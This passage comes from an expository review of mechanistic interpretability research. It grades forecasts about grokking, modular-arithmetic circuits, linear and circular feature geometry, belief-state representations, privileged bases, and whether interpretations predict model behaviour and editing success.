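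Some evidence is hard to explain with several of the theories. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new values from their similarity to known ones. Neither contains neural circuits. Miller and colleagues suggest that grokking may be possible wherever both error and complexity guide the search for solutions. This idea resembles the efficiency theory but is much more general.

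At least one broad claim about the cause of grokking failed. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that some researchers suspected that the transformer architecture caused grokking, and that evidence from non-transformer networks quickly overturned the idea. The earliest such evidence it cites is from 2023, before the 2024 paper it cites for the suspicion.

Some of the theories can be true together, because starting weights, the optimiser and rounding errors can each affect the length of the delay. But nearly all of them fit the original curve, so fitting it is little evidence for any one of them. Lauro Langosco, who has studied grokking at Cambridge, told MIT Technology Review in 2024, "I don't think there's a consensus about what exactly is going on." Theorists have proposed more explanations since then, and *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites two from the same year, a "spectral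 theory" and a "weight-decay clock".

### Clocks and pizzas

The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found is often called the clock algorithm because it adds angles the way we add hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks reliably learn it. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a version whose attention was constant and so could not help multiply the inputs. Both learned to add modulo 59 and arranged the numbers in circles.

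The version with constant attention used a different method, which Zhong and colleagues named the pizza algorithm. It averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the average of 2 and 4 points towards 3, which is half their sum, while the average of 8 and 10 points towards 9, on the opposite side. Both pairs sum to 6 modulo 12, so each answer corresponds to a line through the centre, or a pair of opposite pizza slices. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but both average to the exact centre, which has no direction.

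This weakness gives the two algorithms different formulas for scoring an answer:

clock score = cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

A network using the pizza algorithm should be less confident when its inputs are nearly opposite each other. The constant-attention network showed this pattern, but the ordinary transformer did not. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs.

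The clock formula explained 75 per cent of the variation in the same outputs, even though the network did not use the clock algorithm. A researcher who had considered only the clock could have taken this for a rough success. Zhong and colleagues determined which algorithm the network used by finding a property on which the two formulas disagreed. Their account was also incomplete, since the clock network's scores depended on the sum a + b in a way they had not expected.

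Many networks used neither method cleanly. Quanta Magazine reports that about 40 per cent of the algorithms the group found were varieties of the clock or the pizza, and that the group could not decipher the rest. Nanda and colleagues were right about the circuit in the networks they studied, but that circuit was a poor predictor of how another network would do the same task.

Later work has looked for what the different solutions have in common. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes a proposal by McCracken and colleagues that transformers and simpler networks all implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and trigonometric identities in a very different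 model, which does modular addition with pictures of the numbers. So the use of waves seems to be more consistent across networks than the exact circuit is.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalised the clock algorithm to all finite groups.

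They used representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices rotate the plane. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network stores the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each answer by the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The trace of a rotation by angle θ is 2cos(θ), so in modular addition the scores are 2cos(w(a+b−c)), as in the clock.

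In a network trained on S₅, two of the possible representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Deleting what should have been noise under the theory did not change the loss. Networks differed in which representations they learned and in what order. The researchers took this as evidence that networks share general principles (weak universality) but not the same circuits (strong universality).

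Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on the same task and concluded instead that the neurons detected cosets. One coset of S₅, for example, contains all the rearrangements that put object 5 in first place. A neuron adds a number that depends on the first input to one that depends on the second, and the two cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement is in its coset. By combining these yes-or-no results, the network can identify the answer. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

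The coset account had an odd consequence. A neuron with a ReLU loses the difference between zero and a negative sum, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together they compute

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

If the network approximates this function, replacing every ReLU with the absolute value should improve its performance, even though it never trained with the absolute value. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks. Accuracy was perfect and the loss fell. Reversing the signs of both inputs' contributions did no harm, as expected under this account, but reversing the sign of only one reduced accuracy to zero.

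They also proved that counting shared cosets gives scores that correlate with the traces, so the strong correlation that Chughtai and colleagues found is expected under either account. The deletions did not distinguish the two accounts either. The absolute-value test was better evidence because the matrix account gives no reason to expect its result.

Stander and colleagues wrote that they had completely reverse engineered the networks and that the circuits had surprised them. Power and colleagues had published a clue almost two years earlier, a plot of coset clusters in S₅, but nobody had used it to predict the circuits.

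Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices do matter, and they act by shuffling a small, fixed set of vectors that the network has learned. In the main example from S₅, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This shuffling connects the representations in one account with the rearrangements in the other.

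Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a computer program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. The program checks how far the real weights depart from the explanation, so if the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is weaker but still true. On S₅, the program ran three times faster than trying every input, but it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for only 45 per cent of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, so their own explanation is better by this standard.

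### How language models add

Nanda and colleagues did not predict how language models would add, and they cautioned that their measures applied to small networks on one task. But the circuit they found gave researchers something to look for in language models, because ordinary addition includes modular addition. For example, the last digit of 36 + 59 is 6 + 9 modulo 10.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They identified neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and make answers consistent with that pattern more likely. Together, many such neurons produced most of the models' correct answers. This mechanism differs from both the memorisation and the single algorithm described in research on grokking.

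Kantamneni and Tegmark found a mechanism closer to the clock algorithm in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They showed that three mid-sized language models each represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line for the number's size. They proposed that the models add by combining two helices, much as the clock algorithm combines two circles. Experiments that changed the models' activations to match the helix supported its role in addition.

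The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires when the answer ends in 5 looks like a heuristic, but it could also be responding to a position on a circle of period 10. The accounts still differ on whether there is one algorithm behind the neurons. The small network's circuit usefully gave researchers a definite hypothesis to test on large models, but nobody had used it to predict how those models would add. Other researchers had reported periodic number features in language models before Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed the clock.

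### The claims graded

Ungrokking is the best test in this record because Varma and colleagues derived this unfamiliar behaviour from their theory and then produced it. However, they reported the prediction and the result in the same paper, so it was not a forecast.

| Claim | Grade | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Networks can generalise long after they memorise | Unforeseen finding | Solid, and found outside neural networks too |
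| A one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 by rotation | Accommodation, with in-paper tests | Successful for that network and similar ones |
| The circuit forms gradually before accuracy jumps | In-paper test | Successful, but only measurable in hindsight |
| Large starting weights cause grokking on ordinary data | In-paper test | Successful on images, language and molecules |
| More data makes memorising less efficient, but not generalising | In-paper test | Successful |
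| Networks ungrok on small datasets, whatever the strength of weight decay | In-paper test | Successful on modular addition and largely on other tasks |
| Networks semi-grok near the critical size | In-paper test, though the theory allowed either result | Seen clearly in at least 6 of 200 runs |
| Preventing rounding errors allows grokking without regularisation | In-paper test | Successful |
| Grokking depends on the transformer architecture | Failed forecast | Other networks and simpler methods also grok |
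| Networks reliably learn the clock algorithm for modular addition | Failed forecast, in part | Some use the pizza algorithm, and many use methods nobody has deciphered |
| Networks combine group elements by multiplying matrices | In-paper test, later a failed forecast in part | The representations are real, but later groups rejected or revised the mechanism |
| Networks combine group elements by detecting cosets | In-paper test | Passed demanding interventions, but missed part of the structure |
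| Language models add with a version of the clock | In-paper test | Supported in three models; the heuristics account is a rival |

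## Forecasts about the geometry of representations

Researchers discovered grokking and feature splitting by accident and explained them later. They have more often made predictions about geometry, meaning whether a network arranges its activation vectors along straight lines, on circles or in more complicated shapes. Some of these predictions succeeded and others failed.

### The linear representation hypothesis

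Most work on features assumes that they are directions, and that an activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Elhage and colleagues stated this assumption in 2022 as the linear representation hypothesis. One reason they gave to expect it is that networks do most of their computation with linear functions, which can easily read off a feature stored as a direction.

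An appendix to the same paper describes a code that would break the rule. It packs two numbers between 0 and 1, x and y, into a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With Z = 10, the values x = 0.37 and y = 0.82 give t = (3 + 0.82)/10 = 0.382. The first decimal digit gives x roughly, and the remaining digits give y. As t rises from 0 to 1, y climbs from 0 to 1 ten times, so no direction corresponds to y. A network that computed with such codes throughout would refute the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the network would have to learn very abrupt functions and use many neurons to unpack the numbers.

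Researchers test the hypothesis with linear probes. If no linear probe can find information that a network clearly has and uses, that is evidence against the hypothesis. But the 2022 paper notes that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch calls the hypothesis folk wisdom and counts at least three meanings of "linear representation" in the literature.

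### Othello-GPT

Apparent evidence against the hypothesis soon emerged. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello, without ever giving it the board itself. The lists do not directly give the colour of each piece, because a move can turn over pieces far away.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the board from the model's activations. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for nonlinear probes with one hidden layer. The researchers also altered the activations until the nonlinear probe gave a different board, and the model chose moves that were legal on the new board. The model seemed to represent the board and use it to choose moves, but in a form that linear probes could not read accurately.

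Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023) found that the model represents the board linearly. His best guess beforehand had been that the model stored simpler features linearly and that the probe computed the pieces' colours from them. But he had also considered Li's interventions moderate evidence for a nonlinear representation, and finding one would have made him notably more pessimistic about interpretability.

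Nanda began by looking at neurons and found one that seemed to fire on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. Black and White take turns, so the neuron was responding to whether each piece belonged to the player about to move. He concluded that the model represents each piece as "mine" or "theirs" from that player's point of view.

The linear probes failed on this representation because a piece's color depends on the product of two values, which a linear probe cannot compute. Let m be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The piece is black when m × p is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe computes a score am + bp + c. The scores for the two black cases, (m, p) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the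 scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no choice of a, b and c makes both black scores positive and both white scores negative. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda speculates that Li's did.

Nanda trained a linear probe only on positions with Black to move, where it was nearly perfect. It also worked fairly well with White to move once he swapped its answers for Black and White. He could often make the model treat a piece as having changed sides by reversing the sign of one coordinate. However, he tried this on only a few positions, had to adjust the strength by hand, and considered it the weakest part of the work. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that they could control the model with simple vector arithmetic. A separate study, *Linear Latent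 World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found that the linear representation of the board affected the choice of move at certain layers about halfway through the model.

### Whether a new definition rescued the hypothesis

A critic could object that Nanda saved the hypothesis by redefining the feature. Li and colleagues had tried linear probes for the obvious features, black and white, and the probes had failed. If researchers can keep trying new features until a linear probe succeeds, no failure can count against the hypothesis.

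This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis in general, but it is less damaging to the Othello result. Nanda's redefinition had consequences that could have proved false, as the astronomers' extra planet did. The same redefinition had to work across the whole board, carry over from Black's turns to White's, and give a direction that changed the model's moves. Nanda also took it from neurons he had already examined, rather than trying candidate features until one worked.

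Before Nanda's result, Olah had argued in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, that the model might be using a different set of features linearly. Wattenberg thought the representation was genuinely nonlinear. Nanda calls Olah's argument an informal pre-registered prediction and writes that the hypothesis "faced genuine risk of falsification".

Our only record of the discussion is from Nanda, who was not part of it and published his account after the result. Still, Wattenberg commented on Nanda's work and co-wrote the 2022 paper that includes a summary of it. He had lost the argument, so he had a motive to correct the account if it was wrong. Olah's prediction also went against the evidence at the time, although he did not specify which features the model would use.

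### What an optimal predictor has to know

A much more exact forecast came from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists developed to study chaotic systems. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, applied it to transformers trained on hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer sees only the tokens, so she can at best assign each state a probability. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state.

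Their simplest example repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever. It has three hidden states: S₀, where the process is about to emit 0, S₁, where it is about to emit 1, and Sᵣ, where it is about to emit a random digit. If η is the current belief and the observer sees token x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from one given state to another. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

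Suppose the observer starts with a belief of one-third in each state and sees a 0. The process always emits 0 from S₀, never from S₁, and half the time from Sᵣ. It is therefore twice as likely to have been in S₀ as in Sᵣ. Since it has now moved on, it is in S₁ with probability 2/3 and in S₀ with probability 1/3. Other sequences work the same way:

| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | Sᵣ | Chance that the next token is 0 |
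|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

After "0, 1" and after "1, 0", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 1 in 4 chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that treated the two sequences the same would predict less accurately one step later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected transformers to hold distinct beliefs after such sequences, even though training only rewards them for predicting the next token.

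Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, so every sequence of tokens corresponds to a point in it. This example has only a few such points. For Mess3, another process, with three states and three tokens, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

The theory does not imply that a transformer must store these points linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts one such process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Their experiment therefore tested computational mechanics and the linear representation hypothesis together.

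### Looking for the fractal

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3. For each input they calculated the correct belief b and recorded the final layer's activations a, which had 64 dimensions. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the W and c that made

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. The predicted fractal appeared. It also emerged gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

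Overfitting is not a serious worry here, because W and c contain only 195 adjustable numbers, while there are more than 88,000 possible Mess3 sequences of up to ten tokens, the longest the model could read. The bigger weakness is that a linear probe cannot show whether the network represents beliefs or only its next prediction. In Mess3 each belief corresponds to a different set of next-token probabilities, and Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that one is a linear function of the other.

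Shai and colleagues' second process emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities, so it can be used to test whether a network's representations reflect the beliefs or only the probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31).

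However, the researchers found the beliefs only by combining the activations of all the layers, and not in the final layer or any other single layer. They explain that the theory does not specify a layer, and that the last layer can drop distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token. This explanation is reasonable, but combining layers also made the test easier, because it gave the regression roughly a thousand adjustable numbers to fit at most 2,046 sequences of up to ten digits.

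The theory also offers an explanation for Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Both players in Othello see everything, and the board determines which moves can follow, so the belief state is the board. Researchers already knew about this representation, so the explanation is after the fact.

### Harder tests of belief states

Later work has extended the theory and exposed problems with the evidence. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) used the theory to explain the shapes in a transformer's intermediate layers, treating attention as a way of moving information within the space of beliefs. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) repeated the Mess3 experiment with 16 transformers and at least ten times as much training. The belief probe's error fell steadily at first, but between 10 million and 100 million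 steps it rose and then seemed to level off. A finite transformer cannot calculate the beliefs exactly, so the theory of the optimal predictor may not describe such a network after long training.

The most serious criticism is that a high probe score does not show that a network has learned to track beliefs, since recent tokens may already contain most of the information a probe needs. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and found that linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93. But probes on untrained transformers did about as well. A probe that saw only the last four tokens also did about as well, and did clearly better on the two harder versions of the process. The criticism applies less to Shai and colleagues' networks, because their fractal became sharper during training.

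*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the theory describes what an ideal learner would represent but does not predict how a network will generalise to sequences held out from training.

Shai and colleagues made a more ambitious forecast in 2024, that belief geometry would also appear in more general settings such as in-context learning. Balcells and colleagues, who include Shai, tested this in 2026 on six open language models with billions of parameters. They prompted each model with 20,000 tokens from each of 40 hidden Markov models, written as strings of letters such as "F Q V F". They had designed 30 of the 40 for the study, so the language models had probably never seen them.

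Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the represented belief with an unrelated one made the language models' predictions much worse, whereas edits that kept the correct belief did little harm. This shows that the models use this part of their activations, which probing alone could not show. But the researchers had chosen processes that the models could already predict well. Qwen3.5-9B, the model they discuss most, typically predicted about as well as a rule based on the last three to five tokens, so X's point about recent tokens still partly applies.

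There is less evidence from ordinary language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers trained a model on natural-looking text steered by a hidden variable with eight states, and could linearly read out beliefs about the variable's state. Much of this result came from recognising the current state. They attribute an improvement in R² of only about 0.08 to knowledge of how one state leads to the next. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as an open question whether models form such shapes for the hidden variables of real language, such as syntactic role.

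### Coordinates that should not have been special

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that a transformer's residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that nothing in the mathematics makes any one coordinate more meaningful than any other direction. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through weight matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

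If a model's feature directions are unrelated to its coordinates, a large feature should be spread over all of them. In a residual stream with 1,280 dimensions, each coordinate would typically hold about 1/√1280, or 3 per cent, of the feature's size. But Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates had values up to 20 times larger than those in any other.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. The paper also measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. Kurtosis should be about 3 if the coordinates are not special. If 99 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 20, it is above 60. The kurtosis of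 the model's activations was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values depended on the coordinates.

The researchers then went through the possible causes:

- They replaced layer normalisation, a rescaling step that treats coordinates slightly differently, with a version that does not. The extreme values remained.
- They rotated a trained model to see whether it relied on the way computers round numbers in each coordinate. Its loss hardly changed.
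- They trained a model in which a fixed rotation separated the residual stream from the layers' calculations. The extreme values disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates that the layers used.
- They gave every read and write its own rotation during training. The extreme values almost vanished, and the model performed as well as before.

The main remaining suspected cause was Adam, the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training. Suppose the slope of the loss is 3 along one axis and 1 along another. Plain gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. Adam divides each change by the typical size of that weight's slopes, so its first step changes both equally. If we rotated the axes so that one pointed straight down the slope, Adam would move the weights in a different direction, but plain gradient descent would not. Adam's updates therefore depend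 on the choice of axes, even though the transformer's computation does not.

The researchers only tentatively attributed the special coordinates to the Adam optimizer, because they had reached that explanation by ruling out others. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a LessWrong post, later tested the idea directly on a model with 12 million parameters. Training with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam removed the special coordinates.

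The post concludes that the mathematical account of transformers was sound but left out training. This is correct about the rotation argument, which describes what a transformer can compute. The forecast that trained models would have no special coordinates also relied on the false assumption that training does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea that every feature is a single direction. They defined a feature as irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. A feature that represents latitude and longitude, for instance, could be split into two independent parts. A circle cannot be split this way, because one coordinate of a point on it limits the other to at most two values.

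Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and looked at the shape each group formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The days and months also did so in Mistral 7B, a larger model. The researchers then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B modular addition problems about days and months, and found that moving the activations along the circle changed the answers predictably.

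Earlier work had made such circles less surprising. Small networks trained on modular addition had already arranged numbers in circles, and Bricken and colleagues had speculated in 2023 about features that form curves. The 2022 paper on toy models also raised the question of multidimensional features, without committing to an answer. It referred readers to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?", but Olah admitted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the team had never published it.

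Olah argued that the 2022 definition had mixed up the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. He uses "linearly" to mean that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. He considers the linearity claim much more fundamental. If it were false, he writes, researchers would be "back to the drawing board", whereas most of their methods could handle multidimensional features.

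The circles refute the first claim but not the second, and Engels and colleagues agree. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, but they now say that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space. Goodfire has since reported that most concepts in the vision models it studied are multidimensional, so circles may not be rare exceptions.

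As with Othello-GPT, researchers kept the hypothesis by revising a definition after an awkward result, but this time nobody had predicted the revision. One could also describe a circle as two one-dimensional features, a sine and a cosine, and say that nothing had been refuted. Olah suggested using continuity to choose between the two descriptions. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, one circular feature is the more natural description. Engels and colleagues report that the circles do reflect a continuous notion of time.

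### How narrow each forecast was

The Mess3 forecast was the narrowest of the four, because the theory specified an exact position for every input and left only the linear map to be fitted. The claim about coordinates was also narrow, since a few consistently large values were enough to contradict it. Olah's Othello forecast ruled out a nonlinear code but allowed any set of linear features. Researchers had raised the possibility of multidimensional features without saying which features would have which shape. The linear representation hypothesis itself remains the loosest claim, and most of its support comes from cases where someone added a specific claim to it.

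| Claim | Grade | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Networks represent features linearly | Forecast, loosely worded | Supported in several settings, but redefining the features can protect it |
| Othello-GPT stores the board linearly using other features | Forecast, informal and published only afterwards | Successful |
| Those features are "mine" and "theirs" | Unforeseen finding, with in-paper tests | Solid, and later studies confirmed it |
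| A transformer trained on Mess3 contains the belief fractal | In-paper test | Successful, but a linear probe cannot separate beliefs from next-token probabilities |
| Transformers keep beliefs apart even when the next-token probabilities are the same | In-paper test | Successful only when the researchers combined all layers |
| Belief geometry appears in in-context learning | Forecast | Successful in six language models, on processes they predict well |
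| Trained transformers have no special coordinates in the residual stream | Failed forecast | Training with Adam creates them |
| Adam causes the special coordinates | Forecast, provisional | Successful in one small model |
| Every feature is one-dimensional | Failed forecast | Days and months form circles |
| Language models use these circles to calculate with dates | In-paper test | Successful in two models |

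## Whether explanations predict behaviour on new inputs

The forecasts about geometry concerned networks in general. Most interpretability papers make a narrower claim, that a particular neuron, head or circuit explains what one trained model does. Huang and colleagues tested one such claim, the label "days of the week", on new words. Researchers have run similar tests on attention heads, edits to a model's weights and whole circuits, with mixed results.

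### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. They ran large collections of sentences through the model and read the ten that activated a neuron most. Among questions from the website Quora, the top ten for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

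Each of these labels fits the examples it was based on but fails on the next collection. Other neurons had the same problem as neuron 221. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of sets chosen at random, but each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Random directions in the activation space seemed just as meaningful as neurons, since the annotators saw patterns in 82 per cent of their sets.

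This happens partly because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together there. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one neighbourhood and resemble one another, whatever the direction represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets.

### Predicting which rule a network learned

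Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict how whole networks would behave on a kind of input absent from their training data. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well. The counting rule accepts strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. The training strings satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()". The new strings satisfied only the counting rule, like "())(", where the third bracket has nothing to close.

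All the networks got at least 99 per cent of the familiar strings right, but their answers on the new ones differed widely. To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers examined its attention on familiar strings only. In some networks, an attention head distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Only the nesting rule needs this information, so the researchers predicted that networks with such a head would follow that rule.

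Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as predicted. The method missed about a third of the networks that rejected most of the new strings, because they had no detectable head of this kind.

The researchers compared predictions based on the head with predictions made without looking inside the networks. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen one of another kind, where guessing gives 0.5. The head scored 0.85, but a network's depth, width and weight decay alone scored 0.95. The head predicted better than these training settings, by 0.73 to 0.54, for combinations of depth and weight decay that the researchers had left out of the fitting. A similar head scored 0.76 on 79 language models that had learned to turn statements into questions.

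These in-paper tests succeeded, but they were easier than a real forecast would be, because the researchers had built the ambiguity into the data and knew which two rules to look for.

Li and colleagues then made every head attend evenly to all earlier positions, which erases any attention pattern. Some networks got worse at the nesting rule, as expected if they relied on the heads, but others got better, which means their heads had been interfering with it. Li and colleagues conclude that a structure can predict that a network will follow a rule without helping it do so, much as geneticists can link red hair to the effect of painkillers without knowing the mechanism. However, the improvement appeared only when they sorted heads by what the heads did on the new strings. When they sorted heads by what they did on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, removing either main kind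 tended to make networks worse at the nesting rule. The heads used in the successful predictions may therefore help networks follow the rule.

The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who ablates a component and sees no change on familiar data could wrongly conclude that the network never depends on it.

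### Just-so stories

Unexpectedly, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They did not do this on familiar strings, where the shortcut would have accepted half of the bad ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a leftover circuit, which the networks needed early in training and later learned to suppress, but only on familiar data. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through the same stage, but none were still in it at the end of training if they had been trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unused circuits.

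This result illustrates a broader criticism of interpretability by Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers. She argues that explanations of finished models can be just-so stories, which give a purpose to a structure that may be a leftover or a side effect with no function. Biologists distinguish functional traits from leftovers and side effects by studying how the traits evolved, and Saphra proposes studying how a network's structures develop during training.

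Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer one reply, although they do not name her. They hold that an explanation can be more than a just-so story because it has something definite to match. If it describes a calculation step by step, researchers can compare each step with the activations in the corresponding layer. They can also repeat any experiment exactly and intervene anywhere in the network, which no biologist can do with an animal. On this view, a finished network contains enough evidence to test an explanation of it.

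The work on grokking supports a more moderate reply. Nanda and colleagues could trace how their addition circuit developed only because they had first worked out the finished version. Training history also does not always settle the question. Li and colleagues rejected the idea that the heads that interfered were vestiges, because weight decay made them more common, but could only conjecture that the heads were a side effect of learning the nesting rule or malfunctioned on unfamiliar strings. Training history is therefore best treated as a useful extra source of tests, because an explanation fitted to the final network may imply something false about the earlier stages.

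### Finding a fact and changing it

Many researchers have assumed that if they can find where a language model stores a fact, they will know where to edit the model to change it. Meng and colleagues (2022) located facts with a method called causal tracing. It works as follows for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of "Seattle", which was 0.923 in one example.
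2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy version again, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers at one position, and see how much of the probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that step 3 recovers:

effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

If restoring the layers raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499/0.922, or 54 per cent. Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in the early and middle layers. They then designed ROME, which edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer in that range, and it worked well.

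*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicted how well individual facts could be edited. The study took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and tried to replace each with a falsehood by editing the model at several depths. At the layer ROME normally edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change, with a correlation of −0.13. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

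In that comparison, tracing had little variance to explain because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these wider tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variance in editing success, 58.5 per cent on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The prediction that tracing would show where to edit therefore failed.

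Despite this failure, tracing may still correctly show where a model carries information. Hase and colleagues think that where to intervene is a different question. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

### Edits through an unused route

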